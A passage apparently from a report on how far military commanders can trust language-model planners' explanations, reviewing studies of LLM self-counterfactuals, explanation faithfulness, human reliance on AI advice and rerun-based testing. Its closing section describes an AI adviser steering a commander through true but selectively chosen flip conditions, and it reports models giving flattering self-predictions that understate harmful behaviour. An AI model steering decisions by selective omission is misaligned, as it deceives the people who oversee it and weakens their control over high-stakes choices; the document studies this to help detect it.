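If a commander asks the model what would have led it to recommend the ford, its reply is a prediction that it would have answered differently if given a different brief. Researchers call such a reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. In planning terms, it is a flip condition that the model itself generates. The explanation is valid if the recommendation does change when someone gives the model the altered brief in a new conversation.

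### Changes that are too large or too small

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate these predictions are. It tested seven models from mid-2024 to April 2025: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model was given two to four facts and judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease.

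Each of the three datasets contained every possible combination of the facts, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The team collected each model's answer to every case, so they knew which changes to the facts changed its answer. They were testing whether a model could predict its own answers, so it didn't matter whether those answers were right about real people or houses.

For each case, the team then asked the model to revise the facts so that it would give the opposite answer, and looked up the revised case on the map. Validity is the share of revisions that changed the answer. The team measured the size of a revision by dividing the change in each fact by that fact's full range and averaging the results. Excess distance is the size of the model's revision minus the size of the smallest revision that would have changed the answer.

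For example, the income task has two facts, age and education. Education has 24 levels, so its range is 23 steps. Suppose moving a person up one level is the smallest change that alters the answer. The size of this change is (1/23 + 0) ÷ 2, or about 0.02. If the model moves the person up six levels, the size is about 0.13 and the excess distance is 0.11.

In one version of the request, the team asked only for a revision that would change the answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to measure size. The table shows averages over the seven models, with excess distance counted only for valid revisions.

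| Task | Validity, any change | Excess distance | Validity, smallest change | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the request did not mention the size of the change, the revisions nearly always worked but were far too large. To turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. An AI planner might similarly answer that it would recommend the ford if an armoured division held the bridge. That is probably true, but the commander still wouldn't know whether a single company would be enough.

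When asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, the models mostly suggested revisions that were too small to do so. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the best result, with 67% of its revisions altering the answer on incomes, but only 18% did on houses. On average, the models found the smallest working change about 15% of the time. The military equivalent would be a planner saying it would switch its recommendation if the chance of light defences fell from 80% to 75%, when the chance would actually have to fall to 53%.

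Mayne, Kearns and colleagues consider invalid answers the worse failure, because they misstate what the model would do. For a commander, answers that overstate the change needed may be more dangerous. If she hears that it would take an armoured division to change the recommendation, she may ignore a report of a battalion, even if a battalion would be enough. An invalid answer that understates the change would only make her worry too early.

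The study also counts every near miss as a failure. A model that named 55% when the true threshold was 53% would score the same as one that named 79%, although a commander could use the first answer. The team acknowledges that its measure of size leaves out invalid answers, so we do not know how many of those answers were close.

### Why the models missed

The team tested several simpler explanations for these results. One was that a model's answers shift from one run to the next, which would make them impossible to predict reliably. To check this, the team asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow band of cases near the point where its answer switched, and 91.4% of its invalid revisions stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

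Trouble measuring the size of a change may also have held back four of the seven models. When asked which of four houses was most like a given one, these models were right 58% to 72% of the time. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were right at least 98% of the time. One of them, o3, got all 1,000 of these questions right, but only 40% of its smallest changes to houses were valid.

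In the 30 samples of one DeepSeek-R1 model's written reasoning that the team read, the model compared the sizes of possible changes correctly but never explicitly tried to predict its own answer. It often wrote as if another system were making the judgement. Instructing it to predict its own answer for each candidate raised validity on houses only from 21% to 23%. The team suggests that training has never rewarded models for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

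### How much an explanation tells an observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave newer models an easier test. They measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helped an observer predict its answers to similar questions. The model did not have to name a change that would alter its answer.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the newest from late 2025. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair were real records that differed in one or two facts. The observer, another language model, saw the first question and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second question, once without the model's explanation and once with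 it. The researchers averaged the results over five observers.

Their measure is called normalised simulatability gain, the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly after reading the explanation, 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative number means it made the predictions worse.

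Suppose a language model recommends the bridge whenever the chance of light defences is above 53%, and the ford otherwise. An officer has to predict its recommendation for ten briefs that give the chance as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. He knows only that it recommended the bridge at 80%, so he predicts the bridge every time and gets five right. He then reads the model's explanation that the bridge is fast and probably lightly held. He guesses that the model would switch at about 30%, and also gets the briefs at 5%, 15% and 25% right. His accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the gain is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

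In the study, explanations from GPT-5.2 raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, eliminating about 35% of their errors. Across the 18 models, this reduction in errors ranged from 11% to 37%. It was smallest for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, but above a modest size, larger models did not reliably give better explanations.

Much of this gain would have come from any sensible explanation. When the team replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, or about a tenth of its size. The team sees that tenth as evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

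Explanations also reduced the observers' tendency to expect too many changes. When the tested model's answer stayed the same, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. With the explanation, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. Part of the benefit was therefore in recognizing when an answer would stay the same, which is less useful to a commander who wants to know when it would change.

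For the ten models the team reports on in detail, 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The definition does not require the observers to have been right beforehand, so the explanation did not always cause the error. In one clear case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against active intervention. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A planner might likewise cite a rule as its reason for rejecting one crossing, then ignore that rule when considering the other.

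Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for predictions about diabetes. On moral dilemmas, observers did worse with Gemma 3 12B's explanations than without them, a gain of −30%. A choice between crossings can involve trading one unit's casualties against another's, so the results from medical records may overstate how much explanations would help with that choice.

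### Larger models and human readers

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were much better at editing a text so that their own answer changed. The study tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which date from 2024. Each model judged whether a film review was positive, or whether one sentence followed from another. It then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its judgement, and judged the edited version afresh.

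With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model reversed its judgement of a film review 3% of the time and the largest 82%. Across all the tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, but the rise levels off among the largest models. Averaged over both tasks and three ways of prompting, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model succeeded 90.5% of the time and its 32-billion-parameter model 91.5%.

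These rates are far higher than those for the smallest changes in the 2025 study, although some of the models are closely related. The difference is probably due to the kind of change involved. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" alters one word but can move a review well past the point where the judgement changes. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, not how far past that point the edit went. Changing "lightly held" to "strongly held" in a military brief is a similar edit, and it is a much easier answer to give than the percentage at which the recommendation changes.

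One prompt had the model list the words behind its judgement and then edit only those. These edits were closer to the evidence that human annotators had marked than the basic prompt's edits were, but they reversed the judgement about as often (63% versus 62%). A planner that gives its reasons before saying what would change its recommendation may therefore sound more convincing without being more accurate.

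People may also gain less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer variations on yes-or-no questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% of the time with them. The difference is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw the explanations.

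The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question. They also suggest that an explanation sometimes drew attention to a plausible but irrelevant detail, leading a volunteer to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Language models acting as observers gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. They could decline to guess when they had too little information, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. Even so, the difference is a reason to doubt that officers would gain as much from an explanation as the five observers in Mayne, Kang and colleagues' study did.

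### Why a useful explanation can miss the threshold

The officer with ten briefs shows how the two studies led by Mayne can both be right, although they seem to disagree. The explanation removed three of his five errors even though he put the switch at 30% instead of 53%. If the model itself had named 30%, the 2025 study would have counted the answer as valid but too large a change, while it would have counted 75% as invalid.

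An observer mostly needs to know which facts matter and in which direction to predict what a model will do with a typical brief, because most briefs are not close to the point where the recommendation would change. Naming the smallest change that would alter the recommendation requires knowing exactly where that point is. A commander can therefore reasonably ask a language model which facts to examine, but should treat any number it gives as a guess until someone has tested it.

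The two studies also used different generations of models, so models may have become better at naming thresholds, but neither study can show whether they have.

### Tests of later models

Language models still made frequent errors in tests from 2026. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. For example, the models had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their answer, and to write an edit that would. The team subtracted the score of a simple rule, such as always predicting "no change", from each score.

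DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average score, 0.147, on a scale where 0 means no better than the simple rule. Zeng and colleagues describe all the models as far from the maximum of 1. This exaggerates the shortfall, because a model can improve on the rule only where the rule is wrong. If the rule is right 75% of the time, perfect predictions would score only 0.25.

In one arithmetic problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs two pounds less than four times as much, or 498 pounds. The team added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that the note would not change their answer, but GPT-5.5 used 497 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in all ten. An annex that contradicts the main text of a brief could affect a planner in the same way.

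In another problem, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.7 to give a smaller number than the correct one. When asked which part of the prompt most affected its answer, the model chose this instruction, even though it had ignored it in all five runs. Its answer actually depended on the requirement to answer in hours. A planner might similarly credit the commander's emphasis on speed for a recommendation that depended on a unit of measurement.

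*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models base such predictions on general expectations about AI agents rather than on knowledge of themselves. Across nine kinds of behaviour, models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general. Asking about the model itself produced more flattering answers, which understated harmful behaviour. An AI planner's assurance that it would reject a plan if civilians were nearby therefore warrants particularly careful testing.

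Training can make models better at predicting what would change their answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on the measured effects of thousands of prompt edits, and both became better at predicting the effects of new edits. In another test, two small models each learned to predict the other as well as they predicted themselves, which suggests that neither had special access to its own workings. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports evidence for such access. Its trained models predicted their own behaviour better than the behaviour they had trained on. Whether models have this access matters less to a military staff than whether their predictions are accurate.

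No published test appears to cover the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do better. A staff can test its own planner on its own brief by making the stated change and running the model again.

### Rewording a military brief

A rerun is hard to interpret if merely rewording the brief also changes the recommendation. There is little evidence on this for military questions, and most of it concerns old models.

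*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) changed the prompts in a simulated naval crisis and scored how much the models' written advice differed. Its published examples include a pair of GPT-3.5 Turbo responses with an inconsistency score of 0.15 and a pair of GPT-4o mini responses with a score of 0.53. The scores compare whole passages of advice, so they do not measure how often a model would switch from one listed course of action to another.

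*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found more stability. It tested eight versions of its prompt on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 in simulated conflicts between nations, and mostly found no statistically significant differences. But it ran only ten simulations for each version, so it could detect little besides large effects. It also compared averages over whole simulations, which can stay the same while individual decisions change.

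*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a staff's work. The team adapted Palantir's AI platform to develop courses of action for a battalion and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The system produced effective plans for some scenarios, but the team lists inconsistent outputs among the system's main limitations.

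No study appears to report how often a current model changes its recommended course of action when the same facts are worded differently. A staff that relies on a language model would have to measure this itself, for instance by listing the options in a different order or having another officer rewrite the brief.

### Asking, editing and rerunning

Suppose a language model has recommended the bridge, and the brief gives an 80% chance that the enemy holds it lightly. The staff could test what would change the recommendation in five steps:

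1. Run the original brief ten times, each in a fresh session, and count how often the model recommends each crossing.
2. Ask the model what single change to the brief would make it recommend the ford, and require a specific fact or number.
3. Make that change wherever the fact appears in the brief, and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the edited brief ten times in fresh sessions.
5. Compare the two sets of recommendations.

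The sessions must be fresh because a model that has its earlier answer in context may repeat that answer, or may change its recommendation to match its earlier statement about what would change it. Staff should also turn off any feature that carries information over from earlier conversations.

The runs of the original brief show how often the model recommends the ford without the edit. If it recommends the ford in three of ten runs before the edit and four of ten afterwards, the edit probably had little effect.

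Suppose the model recommends the bridge every time it is given the original brief, and the ford in all ten runs with the edited brief. This is strong evidence that the edit matters, but it does not prove that the model would always switch. If the true switching rate is p, the probability of ten switches in ten runs is p¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.74. If the true rate were below 74%, ten switches in ten runs would occur less than 5% of the time, so 74% is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the switching rate.

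| Runs that switched | Lower bound on the switching rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A single successful rerun would give a lower bound of only 5%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the model is set to give the same output every time, ten identical runs provide no more information than one. The bound also applies only to the wording that the staff tested. A better test is to write the edited brief in ten slightly different ways, with the crossings in different orders, and run each version once. Ten switches would then show that the flip condition holds under ordinary changes of wording, which matters more to a commander than whether one exact text gives consistent results.

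The staff can also use reruns to find the threshold, which models are bad at naming. Suppose the model says it would switch if the chance of light defences fell to 30%, and ten reruns confirm it. The threshold lies between 30% and 80%, so the staff tries the midpoint, 55%. If the model still recommends the bridge, the threshold is between 30% and 55%, and the next trial is 42.5%. Four rounds, or 40 runs, narrow the range from 50 points to about 3. If the model recommends each crossing about half the time near the threshold, the staff should report a range rather than a single figure.

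This search works only if lowering the chance always makes the model more likely to recommend the ford. A few trials at widely spaced values would show whether it does.

If the planner still recommends the bridge after the staff edits the brief to say that the enemy holds it in strength, its recommendation may not depend on the information about the enemy at all. An officer should find out why the recommendation didn't change before anyone acts on it.

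Software can do most of this work. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one language model investigates another by editing its prompts. It runs 5 to 15 experiments for each unexpected behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. After the investigating model renamed two variables, the error appeared in 1 of 30. A full investigation cost about one to two dollars in fees.

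A planner could also check its own answers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were very poor at estimating what they would have decided in different circumstances. Its remedy was to let the model put the altered question to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. A planner could test each flip condition this way before showing it to the commander, and print the result beside it, for example "ford below about 53%, switched in 10 of 10 runs". The test would confirm that the condition changes the recommendation, but not that the planner had mentioned the most important condition.

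## What contrastive explanations do for the people who decide

An explanation can help a commander choose better while she has it, teach her something that helps her choose without it later, or help her notice and reject a wrong recommendation. These benefits don't always come together. Suppose a planner is right 80% of the time and a commander on her own is right 60% of the time. An explanation that persuaded her to accept every recommendation would raise her accuracy to 80%, but she would also accept every mistake and might learn nothing.

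### Learning from a likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues measured all three in the experiment reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 participants, crowd workers who do small paid tasks online, chose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. One was Natalie, who is 62 and inactive, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The AI recommended Pilates for her.

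Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The table shows how many of the last five questions people got right, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Condition | What participants saw | Right afterwards, alone | Followed wrong advice |
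|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Only the question | 32% | No advice given |
| One-sided | The recommendation and all the reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
| Random foil | Why it was better than an exercise picked at random | 41% | 54% |
| Own choice as foil | Why it was better than the exercise they had just chosen | 43% | 59% |
| Predicted foil | Why it was better than what "many people" would choose | 47% | 58% |

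To predict the foil, the team fitted a simple scoring model to other crowd workers' unaided choices. The model rated each exercise on its intensity and on how well it suited the person's goals and preferences, with weights that reflected what crowd workers seemed to care about. A second model had the same form but took its weights from an exercise scientist's rankings. When the AI was right, it recommended the second model's top choice. The foil was the most likely mistake, meaning the exercise that the first model rated highest apart from the second model's top choice.

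For each criterion, the program then subtracted the foil's weighted score from the recommended exercise's, just as the bridge's lead over the ford is calculated. GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences. Natalie's foil was resistance training, and the explanation was that Pilates does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle.

People who saw a predicted foil did better afterwards than people who saw a one-sided explanation, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), a small gain equal to 0.4 more right answers out of five. Their advantage over people who saw a random foil was 0.26 standard deviations and only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so it is less certain that predicting the foil matters. But people who saw random foils gained only two percentage points over those who saw one-sided explanations, which suggests that contrast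 with a random alternative adds little. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen foil was usually a reasonable exercise.

The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The team removed people who scored below 20% with the AI's help but applied no such rule to those working without it, which probably made all four kinds of explanation look better.

While they had the AI's help, people shown a predicted foil answered 56% of the questions correctly, and those shown a one-sided explanation answered 58% correctly. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 0.39 standard deviations worse to 0.10 better for the predicted-foil group, so the experiment does not rule out a modest loss.

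How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, which is another reason to discount satisfaction ratings like those in Krarup and colleagues' second study.

Staff officers who compare plans every month might benefit from this kind of learning. A leader who faces one such decision in a term of office would not get the 14 practice cases. The team also tested people in the same session, so the results don't show whether the gain lasts.

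None of the contrastive explanations significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The design made errors hard to catch, because whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too. The comparison could be true without leading anyone to the better option, as with a staff's throwaway alternatives.

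### A recommended plan and a backup

Operators had a better chance of catching errors in the simulation described in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants acted as operators directing unmanned vehicles. For each of 24 missions, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made Plan A the wrong choice.

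Participants saw three versions of the display, for eight missions each. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage, and the third also added uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table is calculated from results in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department.

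| Display | Accepted Plan A when right | Rejected Plan A when wrong | All decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always accepted Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time. The reasoning helped people about as much in accepting good advice as in rejecting bad advice, while the statements of uncertainty helped almost entirely in rejecting bad advice. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

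A statement that fog may slow a vehicle identifies an assumption the recommendation may depend on. It is the closest thing in these experiments to a flip condition, but it doesn't specify how much fog would make Plan B the better choice.

Similar studies gave mixed results. In one that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When it also gave the age of the report behind that reason, the benefit disappeared, apparently because people were unsure what to make of an hour-old report. A staff would want to know how old a report was, so the agent should probably give the age and explain what it implies.

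Later work is less encouraging about whether explanations help people reject bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students each complete 200 missions with a program that was right 75% of the time. The fuller of two displays showed which vehicle the program rated higher on each criterion and how it calculated this. With it, students accepted correct advice more often and decided faster. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though they could have seen the mistakes by comparing the display with the map. They had at most 25 seconds for each decision.

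Tatasciore and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which fuller displays also made people more inclined to agree. In one of them, people became worse at rejecting wrong advice. Another experiment they cite may explain why Mercado and colleagues found otherwise. In it, a fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when the program was often wrong, but not when it was usually right. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong 37.5% of the time, so participants had good reason to check it. If people check only when they expect errors, explanations will help least in catching the rare mistakes of a planner that is usually right.

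Half the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. This did not improve their decisions overall. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice. Unlike a warning about fog, a confidence label shows an operator only how much to worry, not what to look into.

### A language model that answers questions

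*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool closer to the planning tools now entering service. Ten employees of CAE, a simulation company, guarded a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat and three other units. None had military experience. In half the sessions, an assistant built on OpenAI models from 2024 suggested the next step and answered questions, including "what if" questions.

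The assistant did not improve performance. In busy sessions, which had 14 threats, participants investigated 67% of the threats with the assistant and 84% without it. They resolved about the same share, 41% with it and 42% without. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window, which left less time for the map. They asked few questions of their own, about one per session. When someone asked whether more armed units were available, the assistant said yes, although the scenario had only one armed unit.

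Price and colleagues ran a small test of a rough prototype on a fairly simple task and did not compare versions with and without explanations. Newer models would probably invent fewer units. But a better model would not by itself give the operator more time to read, and explanations shown only on request would still not help people who never request them.

### Evidence for each option and no recommendation

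Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that contrastive explanations mostly persuade people to accept a recommendation, because they give the evidence for it and against the alternatives. Miller's own earlier review led many designers to adopt contrastive explanations.

Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, a program that doesn't necessarily recommend anything. The user picks an option to consider, and the program gives the evidence for and against it. A commander considering the ford would learn that it is better protected and easier to supply than the bridge but much slower. She could then ask about the bridge or the air assault and weigh the options herself. Miller intends this for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore.

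His criticism is fair when an explanation leaves out the foil's advantages, but a contrastive explanation can include them. The output of Buçinca and colleagues' program included the point that resistance training might build more muscle, and the comparison of the bridge with the ford shows 1.6 points in the ford's favour. Miller also objects that a recommendation, even with a balanced contrast, tends to fix people's attention on one option before they have considered the others.

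Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea in two experiments. Crowd workers judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, given six facts about it. The program measured how strongly each fact supported each price by its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (P(fact | price) ÷ P(fact | any other price))

A positive weight supports the price and a negative one counts against it. The same measure works for a patrol report. Suppose patrols see no guns at 60% of lightly held bridges and at 20% of strongly held ones. A report of no guns is then three times as likely if the bridge is lightly held, so its weight is log 3. If the staff initially puts the chance that the bridge is lightly held at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the report raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%.

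One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices, also without a prediction. The third group made better decisions than the other two. Its members made the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw a prediction, but they also gave a different answer slightly more often when the AI was right.

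These results support Miller, but the program's prediction was the price with the most total evidence, so anyone in the third group could have worked it out by adding up the weights. The benefit may have come more from making people compare the options than from hiding the answer. A staff could get some of that benefit by showing the commander the scores for all three crossings before telling her which one the planner recommends.

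House prices also have a right answer, while the choice of a crossing may not have one. A commander who has seen all the evidence still has to decide how many casualties to accept for greater speed. If the program doesn't rank the crossings, she also can't ask what would change the ranking, although she could still ask which facts would most change the evidence for the ford.

### Agreeing with wrong advice

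According to Le and colleagues, earlier research shows that people are more likely to accept a recommendation, correct or not, when it comes with an explanation. Explanations therefore tend to improve decisions when the AI is right and make them worse when it is wrong. Miller cites experiments in which people became overconfident because they believed they understood an explanation, even one that contained no useful information.

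In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, everyone who received a recommendation also received an explanation, so the results do not show whether people would have followed a recommendation without an explanation less often.

Some experiments suggest that explanations can help people reject bad advice. In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment with a delivery robot, explanations helped people most when the route was based on the wrong priorities. Those people could check the route against a list of their own priorities, and they saw better routes. Mercado and colleagues' operators likewise had intelligence reports to check Plan A against, and a Plan B they could choose instead. By contrast, Buçinca and colleagues' participants saw no better option when the AI was wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues' students had a better option and could see the errors, but they had little time and the program was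 usually right. These results suggest that an explanation helps people reject bad advice when they have a good alternative, independent information and a reason to use it.

Independent information can be as simple as a reference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. A planner that cites the patrol report behind its 80% figure at least lets an officer read that report.

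Whether a general increase in agreement does harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose a planner is right in 80 decisions out of 100, and an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation. They will accept eight more right recommendations and two more wrong ones. The explanation does more harm than good if accepting a wrong plan is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is probably not true of household chores but could easily be true of an assault across a river.

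### Officers, ministers and presidents

The evidence that contrastive explanations help comes mostly from studies of crowd workers and students. Experts may respond differently, though not always better. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about teaching. When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and crowd workers on 76%. When participants saw only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Le and colleagues cite studies of radiologists who used AI advice less when they judged the X-rays first, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

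Tatasciore and colleagues report that studies of experts in more realistic settings, such as nuclear control rooms and ship navigation, have generally found that showing more of a system's reasoning improves performance. But those experts were often supervising a system and stepping in when necessary, which is different from choosing between two plans.

The evidence from officers is anecdotal. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team on a course for army staff officers asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

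In another exercise that month, Army strategists proposed a far less aggressive policy than the same system had first recommended, so officers do not always follow its advice. However, neither the officers nor the system mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they did not test different kinds of explanation. Their account shows that officers with military training can still accept bad advice, but not how often they do or whether a contrastive explanation would have helped.

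None of these experiments involved a minister or a president. Many such leaders have no military training, so in that respect crowd workers and students may resemble them more than officers do. A leader with little time may be even more inclined to agree with the AI's recommendation, because time pressure makes people rely more on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies for this effect and calls the evidence robust. Evaluative AI, by contrast, assumes that the decision maker has time to explore the options.

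Other differences make the results harder to apply. A president has political goals rather than goals assigned by an experimenter, bears the consequences, and usually hears a planner's advice from people who may have changed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that most studies ask people to accept or reject advice on questions with a known right answer, whereas a president choosing between a risky rescue and a slow negotiation may never learn which was right.

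The experiments give no reason to expect a leader with ten minutes and no military training to detect a flawed plan from its explanation alone. Mercado and colleagues' results appear to support giving such a leader a real alternative and the main uncertainty in the recommended plan, for example that the ford would be better if the enemy holds the bridge in strength. Officers with more time and their own information would need to check that statement before the leader sees it.

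## True but selective explanations, and how to check them

Every flip condition that a planner states may pass a rerun, and the commander can still miss the one she most needs to hear.

### Steering without a false statement

An adviser, whether a staff officer or a planner, can steer a decision without saying anything false. The argument runs as follows:

1. A recommendation usually has many true contrasts and flip conditions.
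2. The commander has time to hear only a few, and the adviser picks them.
3. She assumes that the ones she hears are the important ones.
4. That assumption affects what she checks and whether she accepts the recommendation.

The adviser can therefore change what she decides by choosing which truths to report.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) accepts that one decision can have many counterfactual explanations and suggests that a varied set is often more informative than the closest one. The second premise fails if the commander can run the planner herself, and the third fails if she asks what the adviser left out. But people normally expect a speaker to mention what matters, so if the adviser doesn't mention the enemy, the commander may reasonably conclude that the enemy makes no difference to the recommendation.

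Suppose an AI adviser is steering the commander toward the bridge. It tells her, truthfully, that the bridge stays best unless the weight on speed falls below 0.444. She is sure that speed deserves half the weight, so she approves the plan. The adviser does not tell her that the ford also becomes the better choice if the chance that the enemy holds the bridge lightly is below 53%. The staff put that chance at 80%, but she has not heard that their figure could be wrong by 40 points. If she had known both facts, she would probably have sent a patrol.

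The condition the adviser reported needs the smallest change in absolute terms. But if the staff divides each change by the largest plausible error, the doubt about the enemy comes first. Both measures are defensible, so an adviser that has all the flip conditions before it selects a measure can often find one that favours a chosen condition.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a lender who refuses a woman a loan and tells her she would have got it with a higher income and two more years of work. That is true, but changing only her sex would also have got her the loan, and the lender had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher on the measure that is supposed to decide between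 them. They also show that a lender can hide the selection by announcing a different measure afterwards.

### Design, error and motive

An explanation can be selective because its designers wanted it to be short. Model reconciliation, for example, corrects only the mistaken beliefs that make a plan look wrong. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a robot that has to photograph a swimming pool in a damaged building. When its supervisor, Dave, asks why it is taking a roundabout route, the robot names two places where rubble blocks the way. Later Dave notices a collapsed wall that seems to offer a shorter route, and the robot has to add that rubble blocks that route too.

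Designers can reduce this problem by requiring explanations that no later correction would overturn. In the robot's case, such an explanation would also have needed only two statements. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, notes that one could even consider minimal explanations lies by omission.

Error can have the same effect. A language model may leave out the 53% threshold because it cannot predict its own answers well enough to find it. The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) separate such cases from deception by counting an omission as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. A contradiction alone is not enough.

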